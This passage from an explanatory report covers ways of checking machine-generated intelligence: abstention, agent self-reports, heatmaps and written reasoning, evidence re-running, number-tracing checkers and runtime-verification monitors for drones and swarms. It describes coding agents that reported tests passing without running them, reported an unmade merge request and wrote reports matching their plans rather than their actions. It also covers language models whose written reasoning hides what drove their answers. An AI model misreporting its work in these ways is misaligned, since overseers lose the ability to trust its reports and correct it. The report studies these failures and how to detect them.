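Chenni and colleagues then used another model to make the computer-generated images look like the laboratory photographs, and calibrated on those. The sets now included the truth more than 92 per cent of the time in both kinds of light, and silent failures fell to about 3 per cent. But the sets became much larger, and the method needed unlabelled photographs from the new conditions and no longer carried a formal guarantee. An army might do something similar by collecting pictures of a new front before it relies on the software there, although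 those pictures would not show any deception the enemy introduced later.

### Letting the system decline to answer

A system can also abstain by passing its least confident cases to a person. The more cases it passes on, the fewer errors remain among those it answers. Suppose a well-calibrated system makes 1,000 detections: 400 at a probability of 0.99, 300 at 0.9, 200 at 0.7 and 100 at 0.5. The last column again assumes four hours per check.

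| Lowest probability accepted | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Analyst-hours for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 900 | 94 | 10.4% | 400 |
| 0.9 | 700 | 34 | 4.9% | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2,400 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Cutting the error rate from 14.4 to 4.9 per cent reduces coverage by 30 per cent, and a cell of 20 people would need more than a week to work through the cases passed to them. The error rate in each row is an average. Among the 700 detections answered at the 0.9 cut-off, those with a confidence of exactly 0.9 are wrong one time in ten, so the 4.9 per cent average understates their error rate.

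Abstention can work without good confidence calibration, even if every score is too high, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that this ordering broke down too under cloud. On clear images, setting aside the least confident 10 per cent of cases made the remaining answers more accurate. As the cloud got thicker, the benefit shrank to almost nothing because wrong answers also got high confidence scores. They suggest using other warning signs, such as how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, but they did not show that this would fix the problem.

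Abstention also does not help when the software fails to detect a launcher, or with cockpit warnings, which cannot wait for an analyst.

### What an agent leaves out of its own report

Language models now also act as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and then summarize what they did. An agent doing intelligence work might search image archives, query a signals database and report that it has "confirmed" a launcher. The reader would naturally assume that the report describes what the agent did.

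Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, tested that assumption on agents that write code. They studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had used such agents on their own projects. The sessions included 355,942 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a program. For each session, they compared the agent's final message with the log of actions that the surrounding software had recorded.

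On average, a final message referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. A low figure was inevitable, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical message contained four claims, so the researchers also measured how much a reader could infer. They gave a language model only the message and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken. Its lists matched the logs with a score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. No human readers took part, and an experienced developer might have inferred more.

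Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that neither figure depended on whether the work later needed human correction. Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim. Messages from sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code left out 1.6 percentage points more, a small difference. For the inference test, they report only that the score did not vary with how far the agent had departed from its plan. Either way, thin reports were normal and gave little indication that something had gone wrong.

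The study cannot establish how often the agents' claims were false. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and the researchers compared 99 of its verdicts with their own reading. The model found support for 67 per cent of these claims, and the human coder for only 36 per cent. Agreement was so poor (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that the researchers drew no conclusions from this measure. The omission figures are safer, because a lenient judge would undercount omissions.

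In one of the claims that failed the human check, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained no such action. When the agents' actions differed from their plans, their messages also tended to resemble the plans more closely. If an AI agent used for intelligence analysis behaved the same way, it might plan to compare a detection with radar data, fail to do so, and report the comparison anyway.

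That is an inference, since the study covered only coding agents and 83 per cent of the sessions used a single product. Software that fills in a fixed template for intelligence reports may omit less. The inference is still reasonable for agents built on the same kind of language model, and it suggests that an officer should ask which action in the log supports the word "confirmed".

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

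Some systems also give reasons for a finding. For images, the reason is usually given as a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes earlier work in which a heatmap exposed a serious fault in a network that identified military vehicles in radar images with 97.6 per cent accuracy. For six of the ten vehicle types, the network was relying on the ground around the vehicle.

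Shaya confirmed the problem with a newer network. It scored 99.1 per cent on the same collection of images and still scored 73.3 per cent after Shaya blanked out the vehicles, when guessing would score 10 per cent. On a more recent collection, a network trained on images of two simple landscapes scored only 22.8 per cent in unfamiliar, cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the background was causing some of the network's errors.

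A heatmap that highlights an empty field is thus a good reason to doubt a report. Highlighting the vehicle is much weaker evidence that the report is correct, because it shows which part of the image the network used but not whether the network identified the vehicle correctly. A network that misclassified a crane truck as a launcher could produce the same heatmap.

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the answer, but it often doesn't. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Monitors can catch a misbehaving AI agent by reading its actions or its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*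 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

Written reasons can still be useful when they contain something to check. "The vehicle's shape is consistent with a launcher" gives an officer nothing to check, and a fluent paragraph of such statements may increase reliance on the report without justifying it. With "The image is from 06:40, and a radar return came from the same place at 06:52", the officer can compare both times with the satellite and radar records. If either is wrong, the officer has a reason to reject the report. If both are right, the launcher is somewhat more likely to be there, whether or not the software used those facts to find it.

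## What traceable evidence can a system leave, and how is a violation report made?

An officer who wants to check that an image dates from 06:40 needs a record to compare with the report. That record may come from the software that wrote the report or from other programs running at the same time. Records also differ in what a reader can do with them.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What a reader can do with it |
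|---|---|---|
| Source citation | The system that wrote the report | Open the image or document and compare it with the claim |
| External log | Other software around the system | See which actions the system took, and when |
| Re-runnable evidence | The system, which saves its inputs, tools and settings | Repeat the analysis and see whether the same result comes out |
| Monitor verdict | A separate program that reads the log | See whether a stated rule held, and inspect the events that broke it |

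Citations are easy to follow but are weak evidence, because a system can cite a real image that doesn't show what the report claims. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

An external log is stronger evidence of what the system did, because the system does not control what goes into it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure how much coding agents left out of their final messages only because other software had logged every action. But a log entry recording that an agent opened an image does not show that the agent interpreted it correctly.

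### Re-running the cited evidence

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, consider AI agents that analyse satellite images after floods, fires and other disasters. They propose that every claim carry the evidence needed to repeat the analysis: which images the agent used, when the satellite took them, which wavelengths, tools and settings the agent chose, and the intermediate results. They define evidence validity as the share of claims that come out the same, within a tolerance the emergency service sets, when someone repeats the analysis from the cited evidence.

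Suppose a report contains 40 claims and a re-run reproduces 34 of them. The report's evidence validity is 34 ÷ 40, or 85 per cent. One of the other six might be a claim that 14 trucks are at a depot, when the re-run finds nine. The re-run takes computer time rather than four hours of an analyst's time, so a staff could do it for far more reports than it could check by hand.

Angelidis and colleagues propose measuring evidence validity by having agents work through archived emergencies for which the maps human analysts delivered at the time still exist. They know of no published study that has done this with a satellite-analysis agent, so there are no results yet to show how high evidence validity would be.

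Even a score of 100 per cent would not show that the claims are true, because a re-run repeats any mistake the tools make. The same paper discusses DORA, a set of 515 disaster-analysis tasks. Even when the tools ran in the order that experts had laid down, they gave the right answer 80.5 per cent of the time. About one in five analyses of this kind could therefore be fully documented and reproducible but wrong.

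A re-run would miss another common error. In 38.5 per cent of the agents' failures on DORA, the agent had fed a tool the wrong intermediate result, such as a map of all buildings instead of the damaged ones. The re-run would use the same wrong map and get the same wrong number. But an analyst could spot the mistake by reading the list of steps, which is a reason to keep the steps as well as the score.

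### A real number from the wrong place

A quicker check is to search the system's files for the number in the report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how well this works on research papers written by AI agents. Nine agents had each worked on fifteen open problems, producing 135 papers along with the code, logs and results behind them. A language model had judged each paper four times, and only 21 passed its integrity test.

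The failures were rarely open cheating. About 1 per cent of the checks for hard-coded results failed, compared with 52 per cent of the checks on whether the paper's description matched the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

The researchers then compared 256 numbers from 18 of the papers with the agents' files by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, which left 211:

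- 158 came from the experiment that the paper described;
- 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run;
- 6 were not in the files at all.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers put the share at 81 per cent. One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another reported the older method's score as the new method's.

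Searching the files for the number catches few of these errors. The search accepted 87 per cent of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95 per cent in the other, because the files contain so many numbers that nearly any value appears somewhere. The same error could occur in an intelligence report. If the report gives a count of 14 vehicles at a depot, the log may well contain a count of 14, but from an image from another day or from another depot.

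Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if it fits its context well and fits better than all ten altered numbers. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certifications (92 per cent).

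However, the checker certified only about 23 per cent of the numbers given as results. Most of the rest were also traceable, 57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in the other. An uncertified number therefore needs a second look, but the lack of a certificate is not evidence that the number is false.

A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 52 numbers in the test samples that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

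Two of the researchers labelled the numbers. When one of them relabelled 20 without seeing the earlier labels, only 15 came out the same. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the study may understate the problem. It also covers only research papers, and an intelligence system that copies counts into fixed fields might make fewer such mistakes.

One of its results should still worry anyone who checks only the main figures in a report. Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the original judge, which examined only two or three points about numbers in each paper. But the checker could certify only 14 per cent of the agent's numbers, compared with 76 per cent for the best agent. The researchers hypothesise that its headline numbers were sound but many of the others were not traceable.

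### From a rule to a violation report

Unlike all of these checks, which start from a claim in a report, runtime verification starts from a rule. A program called a monitor checks whether a system's recorded behaviour obeyed that rule. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) places the method between testing, which covers only the scenarios that testers choose, and formal verification, which proves that every possible run of a mathematical model obeys the rule. A monitor checks only the recorded run, but it can work on software whose internal workings nobody understands, as long as the software's actions or outputs are logged.

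Suppose a navy uses software that combines position reports, called fixes, from radar, satellites and ships' transponders into one track for each ship. The staff could set up a monitor for the tracks as follows.

1. They choose a property, which is a precise condition that every acceptable record must meet. Here it is that no track may imply a speed above 60 knots, which very few ships can reach.
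2. They write the property formally. They define speed as the distance between two consecutive fixes divided by the time between them, and write □(speed ≤ 60), where □ means "always".
3. They define the events that the monitor needs. Each event is one fix, with a track number, a time and a position.
4. They record the trace, which is the list of events in time order. This usually takes some extra code, called instrumentation, that copies events out of the system.
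5. They run the monitor on the trace, either while the system is working or afterwards.
6. The monitor issues a verdict. If the verdict is "false", it comes with a witness, meaning the particular events that broke the property.

Here is an invented track:

| Time | Distance from last fix | Implied speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | – | – | – |
| 08:30 | 7 nautical miles | 14 knots | +46 knots |
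| 08:40 | 30 nautical miles | 180 knots | −120 knots |
| 09:10 | 7 nautical miles | 14 knots | +46 knots |

Travelling 30 nautical miles in ten minutes implies a speed of 180 knots. The margin is the limit minus the speed, or 60 − 180 = −120 knots. Researchers call this margin the robustness. For an "always" property, the robustness of the whole track is its lowest margin, and a negative value means a violation.

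The violation report would identify the property, give the margin of −120 knots and show the fixes from 08:30 and 08:40. An officer can check it in a minute with a chart and a calculator, without knowing how the software built the track. This is the method's main attraction for people who can't repeat the original analysis, although finding the cause of the jump may take much longer.

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that supplies a witness for each violation. The witness identifies the point in the trace responsible for the violation and lists the conditions that held there.

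### What can go wrong in writing the property

The 60-knot property has a flaw. If two fixes are taken five seconds apart and position error puts them a tenth of a nautical mile apart, a ship at anchor appears to move at 72 knots. The staff would have to require a minimum time between fixes or allow for the error in each position. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls writing the specification the biggest bottleneck to using runtime verification successfully.

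The choice of which events to log can also lead to false violation reports. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, gives the example of a rule that a traffic light's green must be followed by red. Suppose the log also records when a pedestrian presses the button. A careless version of the rule, which requires the very next event after green to be red, then fails whenever someone presses the button between green and red, even though the lights are working correctly.

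The monitor may also contain mistakes, so engineers usually have software generate it from the formula instead of writing it by hand, and some then prove that the generated code matches the formula. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew in drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the code generated for these monitors matched their formulas, but people still have to judge whether a formula expresses what they meant.

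### "True", "false" and "not yet decided"

At 08:30, the track in the example has stayed under the limit, but a later fix could still put it over, so the correct verdict is "not yet decided". At 08:40, the verdict becomes "false" and stays false, because no later fix can undo the jump. The verdict can never become "true" while more fixes may still arrive.

The opposite is true of a property that requires something to happen eventually. "An analyst eventually reviews this report" becomes true when an analyst reviews it, but it can never become false, because a review could still happen later.

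No finite record can show whether some properties are true or false. An example is "whenever the system issues a warning, an analyst eventually reviews it". An analyst may still review a warning that has waited a year, and even if analysts have reviewed every warning so far, they may never review the next one. A monitor checking this property would therefore report "not yet decided" for as long as it ran.

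Bartocci and colleagues give a standard test for avoiding such properties. A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation of the trace would settle whether it is true or false. Vague instructions such as "analysts must follow up all warnings" often fail this test once someone writes them formally.

The usual remedy is to set a deadline. If an analyst must review every warning within 24 hours, the property becomes false as soon as one warning goes unreviewed past that limit. Detecting this is awkward for a monitor that reacts to events, because a missing review produces no event. The air traffic control monitor adds an empty event at the current time, so it can detect a missed deadline without waiting for the next message.

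### An image taken within 72 hours

Suppose a commander requires that every target nomination must follow an image of the site taken within the previous 72 hours. This property looks backwards, so the staff would write it in past-time temporal logic:

□ (nominated(s) → ◆[0,72h] imaged(s))

The arrow means "implies", and ◆ means "at least once in the past", here limited to the last 72 hours. The formula means that whenever someone nominates any site s as a target, a sensor must have taken an image of s in the preceding 72 hours.

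Because the formula refers only to the past, the monitor can check each nomination immediately. The officer handling one target does not have to wait for the verdict on the whole log, which stays open because a later nomination could break the rule.

Suppose a satellite photographs a site at 06:00 on Monday and somebody nominates the site at 10:00 on Thursday. The image is then 76 hours old, so the monitor reports a violation with a margin of 72 − 76 = −4 hours. The witness is the nomination and the latest image of the site.

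The result depends on which time the log records. If the image reached the archive at 09:00 on Tuesday and the log uses that time, the image appears to be only 49 hours old and the monitor finds no violation. The formula is the same, but "imaged" now means "an image arrived" instead of "a sensor took an image".

The formula also accepts an image that shows nothing but cloud, or one that no analyst opened. The staff can tighten it, for instance by requiring that less than a fifth of the site was under cloud:

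□ (nominated(s) → ◆[0,72h] (imaged(s) ∧ cloud(s) < 20%))

where ∧ means "and", and cloud(s) is the share of the site that was under cloud in that image. But each new condition needs new information in the log, and if software estimates the cloud cover, the monitor inherits its mistakes.

A similar property can cover a whole area under surveillance. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) give each part of an area an uncertainty value that falls while a robot observes that part and rises otherwise. The property holds as long as no value exceeds its limit. In their worked example, the limit is 4 and an unobserved value can rise by 15 per cent a second, so it can go from 1 to above 4 in ten seconds. The monitor identifies the parts at risk and is designed to warn before their values exceed the limit. It treats the robot's navigation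 software as a black box. Nenchev and Sotiriadis applied the monitor to a real robot patrolling a labyrinth.

### NASA's R2U2 monitor

The best-documented example of runtime verification on aircraft is R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit), which began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013. Rozier and Schumann (2017) explain in *R2U2* that the monitor had only a read-only connection to NASA's Swift, an electric drone already certified for flight, so it could not interfere with the aircraft. At each time step, R2U2 reports every property as true, false or "maybe".

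One of its properties is a flight rule, that the drone must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a command to take off. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, write it as

□ (command = takeoff → ◇[0,40] altitude ≥ 600)

where ◇ means "eventually" and the brackets give the deadline in seconds. Other properties compare one instrument with another. If the drone's vertical speed has been positive for five seconds, for example, the altimeter must show a gain in height within the next two. The five seconds prevent a false alarm from a brief flicker in the reading, which is the same kind of repair that the 60-knot property needs.

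R2U2's value is clearest in a fault that kept the Swift on the ground for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause. Data from the Swift's magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field, were reaching another onboard computer corrupted. Mismatched settings had made a memory buffer overflow.

Researchers later gave R2U2 the recorded flight data and six properties to check. One was that the magnetometer should send between 63 and 66 data packets a second, and another was that it should register movement when other sensors showed the drone turning. R2U2 diagnosed the fault as the data came in, and Rozier and Schumann conclude that it could have avoided the delay.

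Different faults can violate the same properties, so R2U2 also estimates which fault is most likely. In one case, a broken magnetometer and a particular transmission error produced the same pattern of violations, and the designers could distinguish them only by assuming that sensors break more often. The diagnosis therefore depended partly on probability, although the violations themselves were facts about the data.

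The magnetometer result came from a replay, as did another much-cited success. Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021), in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, ran R2U2 on recorded flight data from the Nova Somnium research rocket and found that R2U2 would have prevented an accident. A replay is weaker evidence than catching an unexpected fault in flight, because researchers who write properties after a failure know what to look for.

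R2U2 has also run on board working systems, though Rozier and Schumann described it as a research prototype in 2017. *R2U2 Playground* (2025) lists deployments on two NASA drones, including the Swift, as well as the humanoid robot Robonaut2, a small satellite and the system that manages NASA's Lunar Gateway space station. It reports that R2U2 successfully checked whether these systems met their requirements, but warns that the tool works well only if engineers configure it correctly.

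### Properties for learned perception

R2U2's properties concern quantities that instruments measure, such as altitude and voltage. Much machine-generated intelligence concerns things that only a trained network detects in an image. Nobody can write a formula for what a launcher looks like, so checking a property such as "the vehicle beside the road is a launcher" requires another network, which can make the same kinds of mistake as the one being monitored.

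*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to work without a separate detector for every concept. A general-purpose image network turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Pictures of similar scenes usually get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how alike the scenes are. An engineer supplies a few reference pictures of a concept, and the monitor treats the concept as present when the current picture's list is close enough to the list for one of them. Temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" then work as before.

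In one example, a robot's gripper must not be holding an object. The reference pictures show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and each frame's distance from the nearest reference picture must not exceed 0.409. Over four frames, that distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth frame exceeds the limit, by about 0.02, and in that frame the gripper has grasped the object.

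Detection depends on where the engineer sets the limit. Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways of choosing it from labelled examples. One balances false alarms against misses, while the other uses conformal prediction and accepts more false alarms to reduce misses. With a simulated car, the balanced limit detected 83 per cent of the moments when the car was at its goal, and 87 per cent of its detections were right. The conformal limit detected 93 per cent, but only 79 per cent of its detections were right.

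With the balanced limit, the monitor's verdict was correct in 98.6 per cent of frames. Like the launcher detector's 99 per cent accuracy, that figure overstates performance because the condition being detected was rare; in this case, the car was rarely at its goal.

The researchers also tried the method on recordings of real robot arms. On a scale that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model that judged the same pictures. The vision-language model scored slightly higher on the longest task, which had four steps. The method got the order of the steps right in four of the five recordings. Five recordings are very few, and the comparison model dates from 2024 and is now well out of date.

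The method has two further weaknesses for intelligence work. First, its witness is hard to interpret. Any naval officer understands a margin of −120 knots, but a margin of −0.02 between two lists of numbers would mean nothing to them, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these properties. Second, the method relies on resemblance to reference pictures, and a good decoy would be close to those pictures because the enemy designed it to look like a launcher.

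Schirmer and colleagues instead leave the network as a black box and check its output against simpler facts. For a network that looks for places where a drone could land, one property requires the software to track a possible site for three seconds without a break before listing it as an alternative landing site. Schirmer also reports flight tests in which monitors of this general type successfully guarded machine-learning components.

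A staff could write similar properties for the launcher by the road. For example, the marked object must be 8 to 20 metres long, stand on ground that a heavy truck can reach, and appear in two images taken from different angles. These properties don't define a launcher, and a crane truck might satisfy all three, but they would rule out a shed or a shadow. An officer could check the witness with a map and a ruler.

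## What does a violation report, or its absence, tell the decision maker?

A violation report shows that a finding broke a rule, but not that the finding is false. A launcher may still be beside the road even though the latest image of it is 76 hours old. A finding that breaks no rule can also be wrong. An officer should therefore treat a violation report as raising the probability of error and its absence as lowering it, both by amounts that can be measured.

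### How far each should change an officer's mind

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system sends out 1,000 findings and 50 are wrong. A monitor reports a violation for 60 per cent of the wrong findings and 2 per cent of the right ones.

| | Wrong findings | Right findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation reported | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| No violation reported | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |

A violation report raises the chance of error from 5 to 61 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 2.1 per cent. Reports occur in 60 per cent of cases with an error and 2 per cent of cases without one, so a report multiplies the odds of error by 60 ÷ 2 = 30, from 1:19 to 30:19. The absence of a report multiplies the odds by 40 ÷ 98, or 0.41, which cuts them by a little more than half.

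That can be enough to change a decision. In the launcher example, a strike required a probability of at least 95.2 per cent. A finding with a 5 per cent chance of error falls just short, but if the monitor reports no violation, the probability rises to 97.9 per cent, which is enough for a strike.

The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 1 per cent of its findings were wrong, the same monitor would flag 6 wrong findings and about 20 right ones, so a finding with a violation report would have a 23 per cent chance of being wrong.

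Measuring the two rates requires running the monitor on cases where the truth is known. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, which applied the same rules about suspicious network traffic, without tuning, to two published data sets. In data from a water-supply control system, 6 of 14 traffic sources were attackers, and the published scores imply that the monitor caught 5 of them and raised 1 false alarm. In the other set, 19 of 11,536 sources were attackers, and the scores imply that it caught 9 and raised 5 false alarms.

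In the water data, the absence of a violation report lowered the probability that a source was an attacker from 43 to 12.5 per cent. In the larger set, it lowered the probability only from 0.16 to 0.09 per cent, whereas a violation report raised it to 64 per cent. The same rules can therefore provide much stronger evidence in one setting than in another, so a staff cannot use the rates from somebody else's test. The researchers were testing whether evidence arrived intact rather than how well the rules worked, and they note that dedicated detectors score higher.

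Breaking a rule for handling evidence may also not harm the answer. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, studied teams of AI agents that combine reports into a decision. One rule was that two copies of the same news story count as one source. Han deliberately broke the rules on accepting and counting reports in 72 runs, and in 43 of them the team still got the right answer. In one run, a later agent noticed the duplicates and discounted them.

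### When the monitor has stopped receiving evidence

Suppose the monitor in the first example is cut off from the log a fifth of the time without anyone knowing. It misses 26 wrong findings instead of 20, and its silence lowers the chance of error to 2.7 per cent instead of 2.1. If it is always cut off, it never reports a violation, and the chance of error stays at 5 per cent.

The difference between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent is small because the calculation assumes that the losses are random. An enemy who can jam the link will choose what to hide. Suppose the monitor misses the evidence for only 200 of the 1,000 findings, but these include all 50 wrong ones. It then stays silent about 50 wrong findings and 934 right ones, so the chance of error after silence is 5.1 per cent. Silence is therefore worthless, since 5 per cent of all the findings were wrong to begin with, even though the monitor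 had the evidence for four findings out of five. The 16 violation reports it issues are all false alarms.

A report of "no violation" is a silent all-clear if a violation occurred but the evidence never arrived. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had a similar experience before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the company's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. The control room received no more alarms, and for over an hour nobody there realised the computers were not working properly.

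At 14:27 a major power line tripped and reconnected. A neighbouring company telephoned about it five minutes later, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of the event. Its alarm system had failed, and no alarm existed for that failure. The company's operators kept using outdated information to discount other people's warnings. The computers had automatically paged an IT engineer about several of their failures, and the IT staff were working on them.

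### The study of simulated surveillance swarms

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor to prevent silent all-clears. They tested it on a simulated surveillance mission in which language models planned tasks for three drones and a ground vehicle. Some mission rules applied to the whole swarm, such as a cap on its combined radio transmissions. Every platform can stay within its own limit while the swarm exceeds the total, so a monitor on a single platform may not detect a violation. A central monitor can detect it, but only if the platforms' reports reach it.

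The new monitor gives a verdict in two parts. One part is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown". The other grades evidence completeness, meaning whether the monitor received all the events it needed:

- sound, if every event is accounted for;
- degraded, if the message store is filling up but has not yet lost anything;
- incomplete, if events are missing or out of order;
- unavailable, if a platform has stopped reporting.

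When a verdict depends on several platforms, the worst grade among them applies. A violation stands whatever the grade, but if the monitor finds no violation and the evidence is less than sound, the verdict becomes "unknown".

The monitor detects missing events by their numbers. If events 6, 7 and 9 arrive from a drone, event 8 must exist but has not arrived. This doesn't work for a jammed drone, which sends nothing and so leaves no gap. The system therefore also has a clock at the monitor's end that ticks once a second, and the software flags any platform that has sent nothing for too long. The clock must not depend on messages from the drones, because jamming would then stop it.

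The researchers compared this monitor with an ordinary central one under three conditions. The swarm committed the same three violations each time.

| Condition | Ordinary monitor | Evidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3 detected | 3 detected |
| One event lost | 2 detected, 1 silent all-clear | 2 detected, 1 unknown |
| One platform jammed | 1 detected, 2 silent all-clears | 1 detected, 2 unknown |

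The ordinary monitor issued three silent all-clears, and the evidence-aware monitor issued none. With three more mission objectives added, the ordinary monitor issued nine across 18 violations, and the evidence-aware monitor still issued none. Both monitors detected the same violations in the table, so the new design did not recover any lost evidence, but with it a commander would have known which all-clears not to rely on. When the researchers removed the check for gaps, the silent all-clear after the lost event came back, and removing the clock brought back the two under jamming.

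The clock needs a time limit, and a shorter limit detects jamming sooner but causes more false flags. The researchers simulated 300 missions in which radio links sometimes stalled for innocent reasons. With a limit of 2 seconds, the monitor wrongly flagged a platform as silent about 2.9 times per mission. With 5 seconds, there were about 0.5 false flags per mission, and the monitor detected real jamming in about 4 seconds. With 10 seconds, there were no false flags, but detection took about 9 seconds. The researchers favour 5 seconds. A staff that could easily wait might prefer 10, while a cockpit warning might justify 2, because a false flag only withdraws an all-clear for a moment.

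Kekatos and colleagues caution that these are controlled simulations with a known right answer and do not measure how accurate the monitor would be in operation. The perfect scores also follow largely from the design, because the faults were kinds that numbering and a clock can reveal. The experiments therefore mainly confirm that the mechanisms work as intended.

### Why some verdicts have to be "unknown"

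Commanders may find "unknown" unhelpful and ask for a monitor that always gives a definite answer. A follow-up paper, *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), proves that no such monitor can be trusted if it depends on several platforms, must answer by a deadline and faces an enemy who can block messages for as long as they like.

The proof compares two missions. In one, a drone's transmission takes the swarm over its limit, and the enemy blocks the report of it. In the other, the drone transmits nothing. The monitor receives the same messages in both missions, so it must give the same answer, and either "violation" or "no violation" would be wrong for one of them. A monitor that must answer in time can avoid error in both missions only if it can answer "unknown".

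The follow-up also found a flaw in the numbering method. If the lost event is the last one a drone sends, no later number arrives to reveal the gap. To fix this, each drone regularly sends a summary giving the highest number it has used so far. In the simulation, the summary accounted for 24 of the 364 bytes each drone sent per reporting period. There were 25 silent all-clears in 72 checks without the summary and none in 69 checks with it. However, 26 of those 69 verdicts were "unknown", in a test where most runs contained a deliberate fault.

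An all-clear also needs a time on it. For the first few seconds after a drone goes quiet, its silence is still within the limit, so the evidence looks complete. Kekatos and colleagues therefore date each verdict to the latest moment for which every platform has confirmed its record. At 08:53, an officer would read "no violation up to 08:52". If the time still read 08:52 at 09:00, the officer would know that the all-clear was out of date. They tested this by destroying the simulated computer that relayed the drones' reports. In all six runs, the verdicts that carried the current time included a silent all-clear, while those dated in the new way included none.

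How much an "unknown" should worry an officer depends on why the evidence is missing. In the example of 1,000 findings, suppose the monitor marks the 200 it could not check as "unknown". If the evidence was lost at random, about 5 per cent of those 200 are wrong, the same rate as among all 1,000. If the enemy chose which evidence to block so as to hide all 50 errors, 25 per cent are wrong. During jamming, an "unknown" may therefore mean that a finding is more likely than average to be wrong.

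### Can lost evidence create a false violation?

The rule that a violation stands even when evidence is incomplete relies on the swarm study's claim that losing evidence "can withhold a verdict but never fabricate one". This is true for the cap on transmissions. Losing reports can only make the total look smaller, so if the reports that arrived exceed the cap, the swarm violated it. The claim also holds for any other violation that particular events establish and that no further event could cancel.

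But two of the three rules in the main test contain the condition "no prior authorisation", and the claim seems to be false for those two. Suppose headquarters authorises a drone to enter a sensitive zone at 09:00, but the record of this never reaches the monitor. The drone enters at 09:05. The monitor has a record of the entry but not of the authorisation, so it reports a violation that did not happen.

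The study lists both rules among those whose violations no further event could cancel. By the study's definition they don't belong there, because the violation disappears as soon as the missing authorisation turns up. The experiments did not expose this problem. Replaying a harmless mission with the same faults produced no false violations, but the faults the study describes for this test were a lost observation report and a jammed platform, not a lost authorisation.

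The completeness grade would give a careful reader some protection. If headquarters numbers its messages, the lost authorisation leaves a gap in the sequence, and the verdict reads "violation, incomplete". But an officer who had learned that a violation verdict holds even when the evidence is incomplete might ignore the second word. A safer rule would also return "unknown" when a violation depends on something not having happened, unless the relevant records are complete. The follow-up paper requires this kind of proof for claims that no drone observed an area. Every platform must confirm how many events it recorded in the period, and the monitor must hold all of them. Headquarters could confirm its authorisations in the same way.

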